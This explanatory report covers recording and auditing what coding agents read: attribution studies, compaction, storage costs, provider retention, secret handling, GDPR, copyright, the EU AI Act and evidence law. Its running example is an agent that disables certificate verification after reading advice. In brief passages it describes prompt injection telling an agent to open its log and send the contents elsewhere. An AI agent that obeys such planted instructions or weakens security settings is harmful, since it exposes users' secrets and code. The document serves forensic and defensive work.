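Voria and colleagues also state that they did not compare these commits with commits made without the instruction. An agent may follow a naming rule because the surrounding code already does, or because most projects do. The study also infers exposure by linking each commit to the version of the file that was current at the time, without a record that the agent loaded it. The 37.3% is easier to interpret, because it shows that a file's presence in the repository is poor evidence that the code will reflect all its instructions.

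### Influence from the model's training

The run's read records don't include what the model learned in training. If the model had already learned the workaround, the page could support the change without having made it more likely.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from the documentation for pandas, a Python data library. A passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1. If the model already knows this, removing the passage doesn't change the answer, so the passage's attribution score may be close to zero. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the passage was irrelevant.

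They tested ContextCite and three similar methods on 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each question came with three passages from material they had trained the model on and three based on material it hadn't seen. Training changed the methods' rankings considerably. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means complete agreement. None of the methods could reliably show whether support came from the passages or from training.

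The shop can estimate the role of training by removing every document that contains the advice. If the agent still turns off the check in 4 of 20 runs, those runs reflect the model's training, the rest of the context, or both. If the advice names a setting that first appeared after the developers collected the model's training data, the agent must have got that name from something it read.

### Summaries and memories

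Compaction creates text that nobody fetched or opened, such as a summary that says "certificate errors: disable verification". The harness should store the summary, hash it and link it to the messages it replaced. The shop can then run one test with the advice removed from the page and another with it removed from the summary.

A summary can also influence the code by leaving something out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If the developer had told the shop's agent never to weaken security settings, and compaction dropped that instruction, the page might have persuaded the agent only after the instruction was gone. To test this, the shop would restore the instruction to the summary and leave the page in place.

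Memories from earlier sessions can also carry the advice. If the current session didn't record loading such a note, investigators may test every page in the run and find that none affected the commit. Merging notes can also hide where they came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite another study in which merged memories lost restrictions attached to their sources in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.

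In rare cases, text can influence a model even though it is absent from the current request, because some servers keep the results of processing earlier text to avoid repeating the work. In a third study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a harness abandoned a line of work and removed it from the conversation, but the server kept the processed data. This changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and clearing the data fixed all of them. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open across such a rollback. A gateway's copy of the request would not contain the discarded text, so the harness also needs to record which server session each request used and whether a rollback cleared it.

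## What the records cost to make and keep

Recording what a coding agent reads barely slows it down, and storing the text is cheap. Costs rise sharply if the harness saves the whole context at every call or the agent works from screenshots. After an incident, paying people to read the archive can cost more than a year of storage.

Suppose the shop runs its agent 1,000 times a day. In each run, the agent reads 300 documents of 20 KB each, and the harness writes 1,000 records covering those reads as well as edits, commands and compaction.

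### Delay during a run

Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 records in the software from their fault-tracing study. Most kinds of record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds. A compaction record took 82 microseconds because the program also compares identifiers in the text before and after compaction. The average record was 524 bytes, so 1,000 records take up about half a megabyte.

The table also assumes that the computer hashes 500 MB a second and takes 5.4 milliseconds to save a document safely to disk, the fastest median in Arslan's tests of Janus.

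| Task | Time for each | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Hash 300 documents | 40 microseconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Write 1,000 records | About 20 microseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Wait for the disk to save 300 documents | 5.4 milliseconds | 1.6 seconds |

Even the disk's 1.6 seconds is short next to dozens of model calls that may take several seconds each. Checking content can take much longer than recording it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a scanner that adds 8.3 milliseconds before an action, and checking whether a summary preserved the user's constraints takes an extra model call.

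### Tracing files under load

Tracing in the operating system is more demanding, because one build can open thousands of files in seconds. A recorder that can't keep up slows the computer or drops records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with Nitro, a recorder that runs inside the Linux kernel through eBPF.

Nitro adds each new record to a running cryptographic tag and immediately replaces the key. An attacker who takes over the computer a moment later can't find the old key, so can't forge the earlier records. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro also moves records out of the kernel in larger, less frequent batches than earlier recorders did.

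In seven stress tests, the best earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, lost 31% to 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. In the test closest to a coding agent's work, compiling the Linux kernel, QuickLog2 lost 31% of the data and Nitro lost none. Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs such as a web browser.

A variant called Nitro-R drops a record if the same process repeats the same system call with the same arguments within a second. This cut redundant records by 88% in the stress tests and 50% with ordinary programs. Dropping records is risky for an audit trail, because a file can change between two reads and the dropped record may be for the contents the agent used. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version where log integrity matters more. A harness that writes only a few records a second doesn't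 need either version.

### Storing the documents

The shop's documents add up as follows, before compression and the removal of duplicates:

`300 documents × 20 KB = 6 MB per run`

`6 MB × 1,000 runs = 6 GB per day`

`6 GB × 365 days = 2.2 TB per year`

In September 2026, Amazon's list price for standard storage in its Northern Virginia region was $0.023 per GB a month. At that price, the shop would pay about $300 over the first year as the archive filled up, and the bill would reach about $50 a month by the end of that year.

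Uploading the documents could cost more than storing them. An example in AWS's *Amazon S3* uses a rate of $0.005 per 1,000 uploads for one type of storage. At that rate, uploading 300,000 separate documents a day would cost about $550 a year. Combining each run's documents into one file would reduce this to about $2.

Combining small files also saves money in the cheaper storage classes, which charge extra for them. In Standard-IA, AWS bills a 20 KB document as if it were 128 KB. In Deep Archive, it adds 40 KB of billable metadata to each file and charges the standard rate for 8 KB of that. The table shows the monthly bill for a full year's documents.

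| Storage class | Price per GB a month | Separate documents | One file per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.023 | $50 | $50 |
| Standard-IA | $0.0125 | $175 | $27 |
| Deep Archive | $0.00099 | $26 | $2 |

With combined files, the shop needs an index of where each document begins, and it has to rewrite a whole file to delete one document.

The shop also needs a backup elsewhere, which doubles the storage bill. Sending a year's documents to another region would add about $44 at $0.02 per GB, the rate in one of AWS's examples.

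### How much agents read in practice

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 bug-fixing tasks, four times each. They counted tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. On average, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. When the same model repeated a task, its longest run, measured in tokens, was typically about twice as long as its shortest.

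These totals count the same text many times, because the agent resends the conversation in every round. Bai and colleagues describe one run that took 31 rounds. If a run of that length processed 2 million input tokens while its context grew steadily, it would contain only about 125,000 tokens of distinct text, or half a megabyte at four bytes per token. The shop's 6 MB is therefore probably high for a single bug fix, though longer tasks involve more reading. Bai and colleagues did not count distinct documents, and they tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2.

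For several of the less efficient models, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. If the agent rereads the same lines of an unchanged file, a content-addressed store needs no extra copy. If it reads a different range of lines, the store needs a second copy, unless the harness stores the whole file once and records which lines the agent received.

### Saving the whole context at every call

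A gateway that saves every request in full stores far more than the agent read. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. The total for `n` calls is:

`2,000 × n × (n + 1) / 2`

| Calls in the run | Tokens stored when saving every request | Tokens stored when saving each piece once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | 20,000 |
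| 100 | 10.1 million | 200,000 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | 400,000 |

At 100 calls, the gateway stores about 50 times as much text as it needs to. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total stored. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its work on earlier text, doesn't reduce this storage. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that caching can lower the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens processed. Compressing each request separately leaves most of the repetition in place, because it is between requests.

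The gateway can instead put each message, document and tool definition in a content-addressed store and, for each call, save only an ordered list of hashes. A program can then rebuild what the model received at call 60 by fetching the listed pieces and joining them in order. The gateway should also save a hash of the complete request, so that an investigator can check the rebuilt version against it.

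Over 100 calls, with one new piece per call, the lists contain 5,050 hashes and take up about 160 KB, while the full requests would take up about 40 MB. The gateway can shorten the lists by saving only a reference to the previous list and the hash of the new piece. After compaction, it starts a new list that includes the summary.

### Screenshots and build output

Screenshots can take up more space than all the text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that 1,000 of them take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. At 500 KB each, 1,000 screenshots per run would add up to about 180 TB a year, and the shop's storage bill would reach roughly $4,200 a month.

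Removing duplicate screenshots saves little storage, because even an on-screen clock makes each image different. The shop can't retake a screenshot once the screen has changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only part of the image or the differences between successive images. Saving the differences is safer if the shop can rebuild each image exactly, because cropping may remove the text that misled the agent.

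A build might print 50 MB of messages, more than eight times the size of the run's documents. The model often receives only a short preview, which the harness should always keep. The full output is less important, so the shop could compress it and delete it after a few weeks. If the agent later opens the saved output, the part it reads enters the context, so the harness should keep a separate copy of that part.

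### Anchoring many runs

Anchoring on a public blockchain could cost more than everything else. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, one anchor costs about $6.89 on Ethereum and $0.0023 on the cheaper network. The shop could anchor each run separately, or combine the newest hashes from all its runs in one Merkle tree and anchor the root.

| Schedule | Anchors a year | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
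|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 365,000 | $2.5 million | $840 |
| All runs together, every minute | 525,600 | $3.6 million | $1,200 |
| All runs together, every hour | 8,760 | $60,000 | $20 |
| All runs together, every day | 365 | $2,500 | Less than $1 |

Hourly combined anchors on the cheaper network cost little however many runs the shop adds, but they leave gaps of an hour.

### Searching and reading the archive

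Named fields make records much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the safety check on one harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct one. The researchers chose the questions themselves and did not test a mature logging product, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

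An index of hashes, runs, addresses and commits takes little space, but an index for finding passages takes much more. A 20 KB document has roughly 3,300 words and nearly as many five-word sequences. Storing an 8-byte fingerprint for each sequence takes about 26 KB, more than the document.

If investigations are rare, the shop can skip the passage index and search the documents directly. At 500 MB a second, one program would search a year's documents in about 73 minutes. This works only if the documents aren't in Deep Archive, because AWS has to restore files from there before anyone can read them.

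At two minutes per document, an investigator needs ten hours to skim the 300 documents from one run. At an assumed $75 an hour, that costs $750, not counting any reruns, which is more than the first year's storage. Skimming a shortlist of five documents would take ten minutes.

### Relying on the model provider's copy

Providers keep most copies for only weeks. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and the policies of Google and Google Cloud.

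| Data | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's stored responses from the Responses API | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI's Conversations API | Until the customer deletes the data |
| Anthropic's API inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API data for abuse monitoring | 55 days |
| Google Cloud's prompt logs for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days |

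Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems flag them as violating its usage policy. The default in Anthropic's *API and data retention* is shorter than the one in the table. Under that default, the company keeps no conversation content except for models such as Fable and Mythos, which require 30 days of retention. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company needs this data to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests.

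The shop's agent read the documentation page on 14 October. A copy kept for 30 days would be gone by 13 November, about when somebody noticed the certificate setting. A copy kept for 55 days would last until 8 December, but Google keeps copies that long for abuse monitoring, not as an archive for customers.

Under zero data retention, which is available to eligible customers, the provider may keep no copy at all. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for Claude Code on its enterprise plan, although some models require retention by default. A company that chooses zero retention for privacy therefore needs its own archive even more.

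Some services do keep records for the customer. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer. These logs are on by default for one Gemini interface, and for another in projects created since 26 October 2026. Anthropic's Compliance API stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines for six years by default. It does not store transcripts of sessions under zero data retention. The transcripts come from the users' machines, so they may share any gaps in the harness's own log.

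Even a complete copy of the model traffic would lack the HTML that the documentation site sent and the details of the fetch. OpenAI notes that outside MCP servers follow their own retention policies. If the shop relies on its provider to keep the evidence, it could lose that evidence when a retention period ends, a setting changes or the shop closes its account.

### Three levels of recording

The shop could keep only records and hashes, also keep copies of documents from outside the repository, or keep every document. The table assumes that 30 of the 300 documents came from outside and that no run includes screenshots.

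| | Hashes only | Copies of outside documents | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored per run | 0.5 MB | 1.1 MB | 6.5 MB |
| Stored after one year | 0.19 TB | 0.41 TB | 2.4 TB |
| Monthly storage bill after one year | $4 | $9 | $55 |
| Did the agent read this exact text? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did the web page advise? | Only if somebody else has the text | Yes | Yes |
| Which other runs read the same passage? | Only runs that read an identical document | Runs that read it in an outside document | All recorded runs that read it |
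| What did an uncommitted draft or a test result contain? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the shop rerun the task with the same documents? | Rarely | Partly, if Git still has the project files | Yes, until the agent requests something new |

Keeping only hashes saves about $50 a month but loses the text the shop needs most, the documentation page. Copying outside documents costs about $5 a month more than keeping hashes alone. The shop can recover unchanged project files from Git, provided each read record includes the file's path and the commit it came from. The biggest gap is text that exists nowhere else, such as uncommitted drafts and command output.

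The shop can afford to keep all text at first. It could store every document for 90 days, at about $14 a month, and then keep only outside documents and uncommitted text, subject to any legal limits. Shah and Kathrotia add an exception for memory. If the agent saved a note for later sessions, the shop should keep the parts of the conversation the note was based on for as long as the note exists.

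## Secrets, personal data, copyright and legal duties

An archive of everything a coding agent reads will contain passwords, private code and personal data. While fixing a payment bug, the shop's agent might open a settings file with the database password, print a customer's order from a test database, and read an issue in which a colleague pasted a log full of email addresses. This material normally sits in separate systems with separate access rules. The audit trail copies it into one place, so anyone who breaks into the archive gets all of it. The hash chain and backups also make the material hard to remove. If the log is on the developer's machine, an attacker could also use prompt injection to instruct the agent to open it and send its contents elsewhere.

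### Passwords and keys

Gryph marks every read of a file that usually holds secrets, such as `.env` or anything in the `.ssh` and `.aws` folders. According to SafeDep, a team can list these reads with one command to see whether any agent opened the team's credentials that week.

A file's path doesn't help when the secret appears elsewhere, such as in an issue or in the output of a command that prints environment settings. Gryph therefore also removes secrets from the text it captures, although the flaw in GitLab's advisory shows that this can fail. Such filters recognise keys with a fixed format more easily than passwords, which can look like any other word. They also can't tell private code from public code.

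SafeDep recommends keeping the log on the developer's machine, because sending every read to a cloud service would create the kind of exposure the log is supposed to reveal. But the agent's own commands can access a local log. The shop could instead let each machine add to a central archive that only investigators can read.

Removing a secret also changes the evidence, because the redacted copy no longer matches the hash of what the agent read. The read record should have hashes of both the original and the redacted copy, and a note of what the filter removed. If the secret is a password or key, the shop should also replace it so that any archived copy no longer works, though it can't do this for a customer's address.

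### Guessing the text behind a hash

Sharif's log format relies on plain SHA-256 hashes for privacy, but these don't hide text that an attacker can guess. The table shows how long it takes to hash every candidate at one billion hashes a second, a rate that a single graphics card can reach.

| Value behind the hash | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit customer number | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
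| Ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| Password of eight lowercase letters | 209 billion | 3.5 minutes |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

A long document is also easy to guess if only a small part of it is unknown. Suppose Git holds a template of the shop's settings file with the password left blank. An attacker can try one password after another, hashing the whole file each time.

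Merkle trees can leak text in the same way. When the shop proves to the documentation's maintainers that the third of four records belongs to a tree, it gives them the fourth record's hash. If the fourth record is short and predictable, they can guess its contents. Adding a long random value to every record before hashing it prevents this.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation. The standard method is called HMAC:

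`tag = HMAC(key, document)`

Nobody can test a guess without the key, so the key must be long, random and stored away from the log. A random value stored next to the hash, often called a salt, is not enough, because an attacker who reads the log can add it to every guess.

Outsiders can't check a keyed hash without the shop's key, so plain hashes are better for public pages. In its signed statement about the commit, the shop could keep the plain hash of the documentation page but should use a keyed hash for the colleague's issue.

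### Deleting a document by destroying its key

The shop can make one document unreadable without changing the log:

1. When the agent reads a document, the recorder creates two random keys for it, one for encryption and one for the keyed hash.
2. The recorder encrypts the copy, saves it in the archive and puts the keys in a separate store.
3. It writes a read record with the document's keyed hash and a plain hash of the encrypted copy, and adds the record to the chain.
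4. To delete the document, the shop destroys both keys and then the encrypted copy.

The read record stays the same, so the chain still verifies and earlier timestamps remain valid. Sharif's draft instead replaces the record with a tombstone and states that this removes all personal data from it. That statement is too strong because the tombstone keeps the record's ID, time and plain hash, so someone who can guess the deleted fields can check the guess against the hash.

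Suppose the shop destroys the keys for the colleague's issue:

| Task | Possible afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Show that the run read a document at the recorded time | Yes |
| Show that nobody has changed the read record | Yes |
| Read the issue's text | No |
| Check a copy of the issue that somebody else supplies | No |
| Find other runs that read the same passage | No |
| Rerun the task with the same text | No |

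A plain hash would let the shop check a copy that the colleague supplies later, but it would also let an attacker test guesses.

The shop also can't prove that it destroyed every copy of the keys, and a forgotten backup of the key store would make the text readable again. The text may also survive in saved requests to the model, compaction summaries, memory notes and the provider's logs. The index for passage searches is another trace, because anyone can hash a likely five-word sequence and look for its fingerprint. The shop should use its lineage records to find all these copies and index entries before it destroys the keys. Some read records also contain personal data, for instance in the address of someone's profile page, so the recorder should encrypt those fields too.

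If each document has a different key, the store can't detect duplicate texts. A private index of hashes made with a single key solves this. The shop can delete individual entries from the index because it isn't part of the chain.

### The GDPR and append-only logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when an organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the organisation needs for a legal claim. The shop could keep the colleague's issue during a dispute with the agent's vendor, but it can't keep every issue forever in case a dispute arises.

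The *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) deal with erasure from records that are hard to change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, released a draft for comment in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* (2026) found very few changes between the two.

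The EDPB advises organisations not to put personal data on a blockchain. If they must, it advises them to store only something that proves the data existed, such as a keyed hash, and to keep the data elsewhere. Personal data still counts as personal data after it is encrypted or hashed. Destroying the key makes encrypted text unintelligible only if the key has not already leaked, and only until somebody breaks the encryption.

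Organisations have to plan for erasure from the start. They can't excuse a failure to erase data because the technology makes it impossible, or assume that the lifetime of the chain is an acceptable retention period. The EDPB accepts that deleting data held elsewhere may be enough if nobody can then identify the person from what remains on the chain. The entry left behind loses its meaning, but others can still use it to verify the other entries. Destroying the shop's keys has the same effect. However, the EDPB also advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, so a keyed hash there is a fallback and not a guarantee of compliance.

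Most of this concerns chains that many parties copy. Part of the EDPB guidelines does not cover chains that a single organisation runs for itself. The shop's internal log is at most a chain of that kind, and the shop can delete records from it. The GDPR still applies to the log, so the shop needs a purpose and a retention period for the personal data in it.

It is less clear whether an anchor is personal data when it contains only the Merkle root of a day's records. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), that can depend on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this approach to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A time-stamping authority that receives only the root has no realistic way to connect it to a person, so the root is probably anonymous to that authority. The root may still be personal data for the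 shop, which has the records. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final text could differ.

### Copyright in stored web pages

In the EU and the US, saving a web page makes a copy, and copyright usually protects the page's wording from the moment somebody writes it. Copyright doesn't protect facts or technical methods, so the shop's agent was free to use the advice itself. A hash contains none of the wording. Many documentation sites have open licences that allow copying, so the difficult cases are pages without such a licence.

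EU copyright law has no general exception for audit copies. A 2001 directive allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process, such as those in a browser's cache, but that doesn't cover a copy the shop keeps for months. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. It is an open question whether an agent that reads one page to fix one program is mining text, and keeping the page afterwards as evidence would be even harder to justify as mining. The directive does let research organisations keep copies to verify their results. EU countries can also allow copying for court proceedings, but that probably doesn't cover every page the shop saves in advance.

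In the US, the shop would rely on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The closest precedent may be *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which a federal appeals court allowed a company to store complete student papers to detect plagiarism. The shop's copy also serves a different purpose from the original and doesn't compete with it, as long as the shop keeps the copy private. That is a good argument, but fair use depends on the facts of each case. A court could also consider the agent's use of the page separately from the shop's archiving of it.

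A site's terms of use can forbid copying even where copyright law allows it. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database can restrict its use by contract even if neither copyright nor the database right protects it. The 2019 directive overrides such terms for text and data mining by research organisations, but not for commercial mining. US courts usually enforce terms only if the visitor had notice of them and agreed. Some have held that copyright law displaces a contract claim about copying. Courts have not settled whether an agent can bind its user to a site's terms just by opening a page.

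The read record should include the page's licence and any machine-readable restriction on copying, because the site may change these too. If the terms forbid copies, the team can keep the page's hash instead of a copy.

### The EU AI Act's logging rules

Three articles of the EU AI Act set rules for logs, and they apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses the system.

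| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after release and during use. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* each set a six-month minimum for keeping logs. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

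These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

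Vendors' pages and drafts written before July may still give the old date. The March version of Sharif's draft gives it, which was correct at the time. The draft also states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement. It recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems, which is longer than the Act's minimum, and six months for other systems, which has no basis in these articles.

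An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields in Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. Writing code for a shop is not one of these fields. The July regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to examine.

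If the agent writes a program that ranks job applicants, that program may be high-risk under the EU AI Act and need its own logs, but Article 12 doesn't cover what the agent read while writing it. Annex III also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a company would probably fall under the high-risk rules if it had an AI system rate its developers from their agents' logs.

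None of the three articles mentions hashing, signatures, timestamps or tamper evidence. An ordinary log file could satisfy the wording of Article 12 if it recorded the right events, although later standards may require more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that lists of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and high-risk AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. This is one reading of Article 12, which is broadly worded, and it concerns what logs should contain rather than how to protect them.

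Laws on security incidents may matter more to a team that uses coding agents. Brömme points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If the shop sold its payment software to others, a searchable trail could help it find the affected commits in time. Brömme stresses that well-preserved evidence does not by itself show that an organisation complied with the law.

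### The records in court

In the EU, national courts decide how much weight electronic evidence deserves, but under the eIDAS Regulation they must presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed, unless the other side proves otherwise. Qualified timestamps come from providers that a member state has approved. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the party relying on it has to show that it is reliable. The shop could therefore get its RFC 3161 tokens from a qualified provider.

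A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for entries in qualified electronic ledgers, which approved providers must run. Bitcoin and Ethereum don't meet that condition, so the presumption doesn't apply to an anchor on either. Neither presumption covers whether the harness logged the page correctly.

In a US federal court, the shop would have to authenticate the log by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the shop says it is. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the shop can do this by describing the recording process and showing that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying. Under the same rule, an expert can authenticate copies of electronic data by certifying that their hashes match those of the originals. The other side can still argue that the log was wrong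 from the start.

The log must also get past the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes a statement that a person made out of court if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. Dai and colleagues call an unsupported harness log hearsay, but US courts may not. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for instance, a federal appeals court held that map coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, because a program had produced them. The shop's evidence would probably divide as follows:

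| Evidence | What the shop wants to prove | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for the page | The page entered the context at 14:02 | Not hearsay, because a program wrote it |
| Stored copy of the page | The agent received the advice | Not hearsay, because the advice need not be true |
| Colleague's issue | Certificate errors really occurred | Hearsay, unless an exception applies |
| Agent's final message | The agent followed the documentation | Unsettled, and weak evidence in any case |

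One exception covers business records that someone with knowledge of an event makes at the time, as a regular practice. The colleague's issue might qualify if the shop's staff routinely report faults this way. Courts are more sceptical of records that a company prepares for a lawsuit, so a log from every run is better evidence than a report the shop writes after the incident.

Once the shop expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can impose measures on a party that loses electronic information it should have preserved and can't replace. The harshest measures require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. A program that destroys keys on a fixed schedule could violate the duty to preserve records, so the key store needs a way to suspend deletion for particular runs.
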